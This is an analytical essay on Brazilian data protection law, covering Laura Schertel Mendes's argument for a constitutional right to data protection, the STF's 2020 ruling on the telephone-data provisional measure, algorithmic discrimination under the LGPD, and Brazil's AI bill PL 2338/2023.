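The inference doesn't fully support her claim, because a procedure for seeing and correcting a file implies a right to see and correct it, but not a right to decide whether anyone may keep it. A patient may be able to read her hospital record without being able to stop the hospital from writing one. To support the broader right, Mendes also relies on the protections of human dignity in Article 1 and private life in item X of Article 5. Habeas data shows that the Constitution treats personal information as worth protecting, and the other two provisions extend that protection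 to collection and use. She also argues that few people will ever meet a paparazzo, while everyone is in databases, so it would make no sense to protect private life only against the rarer danger.

She also gives a lot of weight to RE 673.707, which she calls a turning point. The applicant was a company, and Fux's reasons for access included business planning, investment strategy and the recovery of overpaid tax, which have little to do with personality. The passage about a substantive right comes from only one justice, who qualified it with "perhaps". The case supports a generous reading of habeas data, but Mendes had to rely mostly on her own interpretation of the Constitution for the wider right.

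### What the right demands of the state

Mendes describes the right in words close to Article 8 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People are entitled to have their data processed fairly, for specific purposes, and with their consent or on another legitimate basis set by law. They can also demand access to their data, its correction and, if it was processed unlawfully, its deletion. An independent authority oversees compliance.

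The defensive side of the right lets a person require the state to stop an unjustified intrusion or refrain from a likely one. The more serious the intrusion, the more specific the law permitting it must be. To justify the hypothetical law on tax debtors, the government would have to explain how race is relevant to unpaid tax.

The other side of the right consists of duties to act. The legislature must create rules and institutions that let people use the right, and where it does too little, judges must protect people under existing law. The state can therefore violate the right by doing nothing. For Mendes, that includes failing to protect people against consent that is only apparent. In 2018 she supports this point with the German case of the tenant under guardianship, an odd choice because he had consented to nothing. The 2006 insurance case supports it far better.

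Mendes applies the right to companies as well. Habeas data covers databases "of a public character" in addition to those of government bodies, and she counts every database as public unless it is kept for purely personal or household purposes. On this reading, the word "public" excludes almost nothing. Still, the Constitution mentions such databases separately from the government's, so the phrase must cover some databases that government bodies don't hold.

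### The telephone data case of 2020

The STF faced the question less than two years later. On 17 April 2020 the president issued a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. *Medida Provisória n. 954* (Presidência da República, 2020) ordered telephone companies to give IBGE, Brazil's statistics agency, the names, numbers and addresses of all their customers during the Covid-19 emergency. Furtado and Bezerra (2023) put the number of customers at about 226 million in *A (in)constitucionalidade da Medida Provisória nº 954/2020 no julgamento da ADI 6387*. IBGE needed the data for its national household survey because interviewers could no longer visit people at home.

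The Brazilian bar association and four political parties challenged the measure in five actions, the first of them ADI 6387. As Furtado and Bezerra recount, the bar association objected that a sample survey did not require data on the whole population, and it cited the German census judgment. IBGE answered that the same details used to be in the telephone book. The government's lawyers said that a reliable sample required a large pool of numbers, and that IBGE needed addresses to choose people from each region. A random sample does have to come from some list, but that does not explain why IBGE had to hold the full list itself.

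On 24 April Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure. She found that it did not define what statistics IBGE would produce or why IBGE needed these data, and that it contained no safeguards against leaks. The LGPD was not yet in force, so holding anyone liable for a leak would have been harder. The measure required a report on the risks to data protection only after the transfer.

The full court confirmed her order on 6 and 7 May by ten votes to one. The dissenter was Justice Marco Aurélio, according to the journal editorial *O reconhecimento pelo STF do direito fundamental à proteção de dados* (2020). Justice Cármen Lúcia answered the argument about telephone books by saying that their time had passed and that no data are insignificant any more. The German court had taken the same position on insignificant data in 1983. Congress let the measure lapse, and the actions ended without a final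 judgment.

Lawyers disagree about what the court recognised. Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, compare the decision to the German census judgment and argue that it established a fundamental right covering any data that can identify a person. They wrote before the court had published its reasons, and took many quotations from a recording of the session. Ody and Cunha (2021), in *A construção jurisprudencial de um direito fundamental de proteção de dados*, counted the votes and found that only two justices recognised data protection as an autonomous right. The others agreed that the Constitution protects personal data to some extent, but disagreed about which right does so.

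Ody and Cunha's count is the better guide to what the justices decided in May 2020, but later readings were broader. Leal and Crestane, in *O reconhecimento de um direito*, write that the court derived an autonomous right, along with duties of protection, from the Constitution as a whole. Gilmar Mendes also cited the 2020 case as recognising such a right, in a Supremo Tribunal Federal opinion (2022) on data sharing by public bodies. Precedents often gain force as later judgments repeat them, so a right that two justices accepted at first can become settled law.

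### Influence and agreement

The decision came close to what Laura Schertel Mendes had proposed, and Gilmar Mendes's opinion came closest. As Mendes and Fonseca quote the opinion, he derived the right from dignity, private life and habeas data, the same three provisions as in the 2018 article. He also divided the right into a defensive side and a duty of protection, using the same German terms as the article.

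The resemblance does not show who influenced whom. The 2018 article draws on his textbook for the duty of protection and on his remarks in RE 673.707, and both writers use German constitutional theory. Others reached similar results. Data Privacy Brasil (2020), a research association admitted as a friend of the court, based its brief on the same provisions. Ody and Cunha credit Mendes with foreseeing the problem in 2018, which does not mean she shaped the ruling. She did take part in the public debate, and the legal news outlet JOTA published her article on the flaws of the measure the day before Weber suspended it.

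It is easier to trace how informational self-determination reached the court through the LGPD, a statute Mendes had helped to draft. Weber based her order partly on that idea and cited Article 2 of the LGPD for it, though the statute was not yet in force.

Constitutional Amendment 115 followed on 10 February 2022. It added item LXXIX to Article 5, which guarantees "the right to the protection of personal data, including in digital media", as provided by law. Ruaro and Rodriguez (2023) write in *Personal Data Protection and State Surveillance* that the STF's role "certainly hastened" the amendment. That is possible, but Congress had been considering it since 2019. In *Fundamentos Jusfilosóficos e Âmbito de Proteção do Direito Fundamental*, an article from mid-2020, Sarlet and Saavedra (2020) already thought the proposal very likely to pass.

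The amendment gives Mendes the result she wanted and makes it less necessary to derive the right from habeas data, as she did. But the problem she began with remains, because the words "as provided by law" leave the details to Congress, the body against which she sought protection. The courts therefore still have to decide how far a statute may limit the right.

### Data protection or self-determination

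The amendment mentions data protection but not informational self-determination. Mendes had treated these as two names for one right, and Ruaro and Rodriguez do the same. Sarlet and Saavedra separate them. They regard data protection as an autonomous right that is closely tied to the free development of personality and extends beyond both privacy and informational self-determination.

A right to decide about one's data differs from a right to data protection when nobody has made a choice. Suppose a hospital lawfully holds patients' records and leaves them on an unprotected server. The hospital has not overridden any patient's decision, so a right to decide hardly applies until a stranger copies the files, whereas a right to data protection is violated as soon as the hospital neglects its security. A right to data protection also covers the duty to keep records accurate and the need for an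 independent authority, which a right to decide hardly addresses. The LGPD also suggests a distinction, since Article 2 lists informational self-determination as only one of the law's foundations, alongside privacy.

Mendes could answer that her version of the right already includes all this. In a footnote to the 2018 article she gives it two parts, protection against the risks of processing and control over the flow of one's data, and her list of state duties covers access, correction and supervision. She and Sarlet and Saavedra therefore differ little in substance. But "data protection" is a better name for the right she describes, because only the part about control fits "self-determination". A judge who takes "self-determination" literally may ask first whether the person agreed, the habit Mendes criticised in her thesis.

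## The Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais and decisions made by algorithms

The *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a collective treatise on data protection, came out less than six months after the LGPD took effect. Mendes edited it with Danilo Doneda, Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Jr., and Bruno Bioni was the executive coordinator. IDP, the institute where Mendes and Doneda taught, announced a launch date of 3 March 2021 in *Diretores do CEDIS coordenam importante obra sobre proteção de dados pessoais* (2021). Forense, the publisher, later released a revised and enlarged second edition, Mendes, Doneda and colleagues' *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2023), whose text was finalized in September 2022.

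The second edition has 39 chapters in three parts. The first part covers history, the constitutional basis and the GDPR. The second goes through the LGPD topic by topic, from legal bases and children's data to liability and the supervisory authority. The third covers particular fields, such as schools, hospitals, election campaigns, policing and credit scoring. This arrangement suits a new law, because a judge or company lawyer with a question about one provision in 2021 would have found hardly any judgments on it but could read a chapter on the topic.

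Mendes co-wrote three chapters. One, with Rodrigues and Gabriel Fonseca, is about the STF and the right that Congress later wrote into the Constitution. Another, with Fonseca, is their article on looking beyond consent. The third, with Marcela Mattiuzzo and Mônica Tiemy Fujimoto, examines algorithmic discrimination in light of the LGPD.

A treatise like this is good evidence of how specialists read a statute and where their emphasis differs. Mendes and Fonseca, for instance, look beyond consent, while Bioni and Maria Luciano, a few chapters later, search for the conditions that make it valid. The treatise is poor evidence of what companies do with data or how courts will rule. Its contributors also aren't detached observers. Mendes and Doneda had worked on the draft of the LGPD, and Miriam Wimmer, who wrote the chapter on enforcement, was a director of the authority that enforces it.

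### Four kinds of algorithmic discrimination

Mendes had already worked on algorithms with Mattiuzzo, a lawyer and former chief of staff at Brazil's competition authority. *Discriminação Algorítmica* (Mendes and Mattiuzzo, 2019) starts with the score, a forecast of how someone will behave. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so its software uses a proxy, a more easily observed trait that tends to go with repayment. Companies first hoped that such software would be fairer than prejudiced employees, but a programmer can build prejudice into the rules, and a program that finds its own rules can pick up prejudice from the data. If most mechanical engineers in the records are men, the software may treat being male as a qualification.

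It would be easy to conclude that nobody should ever judge a person by a group. Mendes and Mattiuzzo reject that, following the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The law generalises all the time. Some fifteen-year-olds would vote responsibly and some drivers are safe above the speed limit, but a legislature sets one age and one limit for everybody. What they need is a way to tell acceptable generalisations from unacceptable ones, and they distinguish four types of discrimination:

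- **Statistical error.** The data are wrong, or faulty code leaves some of them out. The article cites a report by the US Federal Trade Commission that put the error rate in American credit reports at between 10 and 21 per cent, depending on the kind of error.
- **Generalisation.** The model works and the data are correct, but the person is an exception. A lender that knows only an applicant's address refuses a well-paid woman because her neighbours are poor.
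- **Use of sensitive information.** The model relies on a trait that the law protects, or on a proxy for one. An example is a credit score that takes account of religion, which Brazil's law on credit records forbids.
- **Limits on the exercise of rights.** The model penalises people for using a right. German credit bureaus had an incentive to lower the scores of people who asked to see them, because frequent requests went together with default. The German legislature then prohibited companies from using the exercise of data protection rights against anyone.

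The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Correcting the file fixes an error. The well-paid woman needs the lender to consider her income, so it has to collect more data about her, which conflicts somewhat with a law that requires companies to collect as little as they can. More data would not help someone marked down for her religion. The statistics may be accurate in her case, so the law has to forbid companies from using religion even though they lose a useful predictor.

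For sensitive information, the article also requires that the trait either belong to a historically disadvantaged group or be "endogenous", meaning that the discrimination helps to produce the pattern it relies on. Employers who expect women to put family before work hire fewer of them, and women's careers then suffer as predicted. Charging young men more for car insurance, by contrast, does not make them crash more often, so Mendes and Mattiuzzo think that higher premiums for them may be acceptable. European law is stricter. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception that had allowed insurers to set premiums by sex.

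It is hardest to decide when generalisation becomes discrimination, because every statistical forecast is wrong about some people. If each mistake counted as discrimination, no lender could use a score. The article does not specify how many exceptions are too many, or how much a lender must spend to find them.

### What the LGPD offers

The LGPD has rules relevant to all four types. Article 6 requires accurate data and clear information about processing, and forbids processing for "unlawful or abusive" discriminatory purposes. Article 11 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on race, religion, health or political opinion. Article 21 forbids using a person's exercise of their rights against them, much as the German rule does.

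Two of these rules are narrower than they look. The ban on discrimination refers to purposes, so a lender could argue that it did not aim to disadvantage black applicants, even if its model does so through their postcodes. The list of sensitive data leaves out sex, age and nationality, though Mendes and Mattiuzzo count all three among the classic grounds of discrimination. For those traits, a claimant has to rely on the general ban in Article 6. Article 11 also permits the use of sensitive data with specific consent, which reintroduces the weakness Mendes identified in her thesis.

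Article 20 lets a person request the review of a decision that a company or authority has made solely by automated processing and that affects her interests, including one that defines her credit or consumer profile. The company must explain its criteria and procedures but may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The version of Article 20 that the president signed in August 2018 gave people the right to have decisions made by algorithms reviewed "by a natural person". A provisional measure deleted those words that December. When Congress turned the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, it restored the human reviewer in a new paragraph, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph and Congress let the veto stand. People still have the right to a review, but a company may now let software carry it out.

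That change matters most for people who are exceptions to a rule. If a lender refuses a man because his file still lists a debt he has paid, the software can run the corrected file and approve him. But if it refuses the well-paid woman because of her address, running the software again will only refuse her again. She needs a person who is able to make an exception, and an employee who merely confirms what the screen shows would not help her.

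Bolsonaro based his veto on the complaint that such rules burden innovation. He argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit and even affect inflation. He gave no figures. The paragraph he vetoed would have addressed the worry about start-ups by letting the data protection authority adjust the duty to a company's size and the volume of its processing. European companies have also had to offer human intervention in many automated decisions since 2018, so the duty is workable, though it may still be expensive. A lender might well stop offering very small loans if an employee could have to review each refusal.

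Article 20 has another gap because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Mendes and Mattiuzzo describe the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years after COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, rated him likely to offend again. His lawyers objected that they could not examine the assessment because it was confidential. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge had not relied on the program alone. A Brazilian bank could make the same argument whenever an employee signs off on a score, unless courts read Article 20 as broadly as the Court of Justice read the European rule in the SCHUFA case.

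### Brazil's AI bill

PL 2338/2023, a bill on artificial intelligence, would close several of these gaps. It is based on a draft by a commission of jurists. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge who also contributed a chapter to the treatise, chaired the commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Mendes and Beatriz Kira explain the bill in a chapter of *Digital Constitutionalism* (2025), edited by Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos. The article numbers given here are from the April 2024 text they use, not the version the Senate passed in December 2024.

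The bill sorts AI systems by risk. Article 8 gives everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, the right to know in advance that they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right to non-discrimination and the correction of bias. Under Article 9, people affected by high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, health care and criminal justice, can also demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human supervise the decision. Article 13 prohibits systems that pose "excessive" risk, including those used for social scoring, subliminal manipulation and predicting whether someone will commit a crime or reoffend.

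| Type of discrimination | LGPD | AI bill, text of April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Article 6: accurate data; Article 18: correction | Article 18: tests of accuracy and reliability for high-risk systems |
| Generalisation | Article 20: review, not necessarily by a human | Article 9: explanation, contestation and human supervision for high-risk systems |
| Use of sensitive information | Article 6: no unlawful or abusive discrimination; Article 11: limits on sensitive data | Article 8: no direct or indirect discrimination, and correction of bias |
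| Limits on the exercise of rights | Article 21: no use of a person's rights against that person | Article 56: a similar rule, but only for copyright holders who refuse to let AI developers train on their works |

The bill adds more to the LGPD than Mendes and Kira suggest when they write that many of these rights already exist there and that the right to contest a decision mirrors Article 20. It covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve the score. It also restores the human review that the veto removed, but only for high-risk systems, which partly meets Bolsonaro's objection. Because the bill prohibits indirect discrimination, a lender could no longer defend itself by saying that it never meant to disadvantage anyone.

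The tiers resemble the two-stage model of Mendes's thesis, with light duties for ordinary uses and specific limits for dangerous ones, but the outright bans go further. In 2019 she and Mattiuzzo used COMPAS as an example of secrecy, a problem a company could fix by opening its software to inspection. Under Article 13, a program that predicts reoffending would be unlawful even if its software were open to inspection.

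The provider itself first assesses a system's risk level, before putting it on the market, so the bill has the same weakness as the GDPR's impact assessments. Regulators can later correct the provider's assessment and update the list of high-risk uses. The bill would divide this work between existing bodies, such as the central bank and the health regulator, and a central coordinator, probably the data protection authority. Mendes and Kira regard this arrangement as the bill's defining feature, because the sector regulators know their markets and a data protection authority knows how to defend individual rights. They concede that the authority would need much more money and independence.

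Mendes and Kira also deny that Brazil is copying the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk as well. They argue that Brazil has learned from the European debate rather than simply followed a larger market. The bill's chapter on rights supports them, because the AI Act gives affected people little beyond a right to complain and a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. The bill's risk levels and list of prohibited uses are much closer to the European text. Mendes and Kira recommend the bill as a model for other countries, though Mendes is judging a bill she helped to write.

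They report broad support for the bill across government, industry and civil society, but the Chamber of Deputies has been slow to act on it. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote until the Chamber and the Senate could agree on a text, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. In July the trade outlet Startupi reported a further delay until after the October elections in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill and 37 others attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*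 (2026).

A separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI might restore human review of automated decisions. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, as TeleSíntese reported in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill also includes audits for algorithmic discrimination.

### Harm without personal data

Data protection law applies only to personal data, and some of the harm AI does involves none. Mendes and Mattiuzzo mention CrimeRadar, a program that forecasts crime rates in Rio de Janeiro. They knew of no case of the authorities using it against crime. But if the police sent more patrols to the districts it marks as dangerous, residents would face more searches because of where they live, even if the program contained only anonymous totals. In that case, residents could not demand to see or correct their data, because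 the program would hold none. A large number of invented news stories that name no real person can also do harm without involving personal data.

A broad reading of the LGPD solves part of this problem, but it does not cover the forecast itself. Article 12 allows data to count as personal when someone uses them to build a behavioural profile of an identified person. Once an officer stops a particular resident and records her name, the LGPD's principles may apply too, though the law largely exempts policing.

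The AI bill is a better answer because its rules do not depend on personal data. It gives rights to groups as well as individuals. Article 21 would require public bodies to consult the public before using a high-risk system, and Article 29 would require developers of general-purpose models to test for risks to the environment and to democratic processes. But informational self-determination does not explain these rules, because a right to decide about one's own data gives no reason to limit a model's energy use or to label synthetic images. Insofar as Mendes defends the bill, she accepts that data protection alone is not enough to regulate AI.

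The introduction to *Digital Constitutionalism* leaves open whether digitalisation calls for new fundamental rights. Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Mendes and Campos write that the need is "less than obvious", since a thorough reading of existing rights might do as well, but they end by praising the volume for advocating new digital rights as essential. Mendes's 2018 article had combined the two approaches by finding a new right in the existing constitutional text.

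Many of the worst cases involve personal data. Mendes and Kira cite a finding that 90 per cent of the people Brazilian police arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were black. The figure is a share of all such arrests, so it does not show how often the software was wrong, and a full comparison would require knowing whom the cameras had scanned. But a face is biometric data, and someone arrested because of a false match is harmed by the kind of information risk that Mendes described in her thesis.

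### Individual rights against large systems

Even where personal data are involved, a right to an explanation may achieve little. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, whom Mendes and Mattiuzzo discuss at length, give four reasons why transparency falls short. A company or authority may have good reason to keep its methods secret; tax evaders, for instance, would exploit a published method of detection. Source code may not reveal how a system behaves if nobody designed it for inspection. A program that draws random numbers, as in a lottery, gives a different result each time, so nobody can check a past draw by running it again. And a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it.

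Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale add an objection that should trouble Mendes in particular. They warn that people who are already used to meaningless consent could also be given "meaningless transparency". A refused applicant who receives a page of factors and weightings has had her procedural right, but the decision stands, so she is in much the same position as a customer who has ticked a box under a privacy policy.

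The problem is worse when many people are affected. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year, one in fifty asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects half of those cases. Only 100 people get their loans, leaving 9,900 wrongly refused. An auditor who found the faulty rule could help all 10,000, including those who never suspected an error.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo largely accept this, and conclude that transparency and oversight address only some of the concerns. They also report a more hopeful argument by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, who point out that a manager who rejects a candidate can always invent a respectable reason afterwards, whereas an investigator with access to the software can change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes. This requires someone with both the access and the skill to run the test. Under the LGPD, the audit in Article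 20 comes only after a company has cited secrecy as its reason for refusing to explain itself. The AI bill would require providers of high-risk systems to test them, document them and keep a risk assessment up to date, whether or not anybody complains.

Individual rights would still be useful alongside such duties. A series of complaints from one district may be the first sign that a model is penalising people for their address, and can show an auditor where to look. Article 22 of the LGPD also lets people go to court collectively, which fits the argument for group protection that Mendes made in her dissertation. An audit may not be enough for the well-paid woman in the poor neighbourhood, because the model can pass every statistical test and still be wrong about her.
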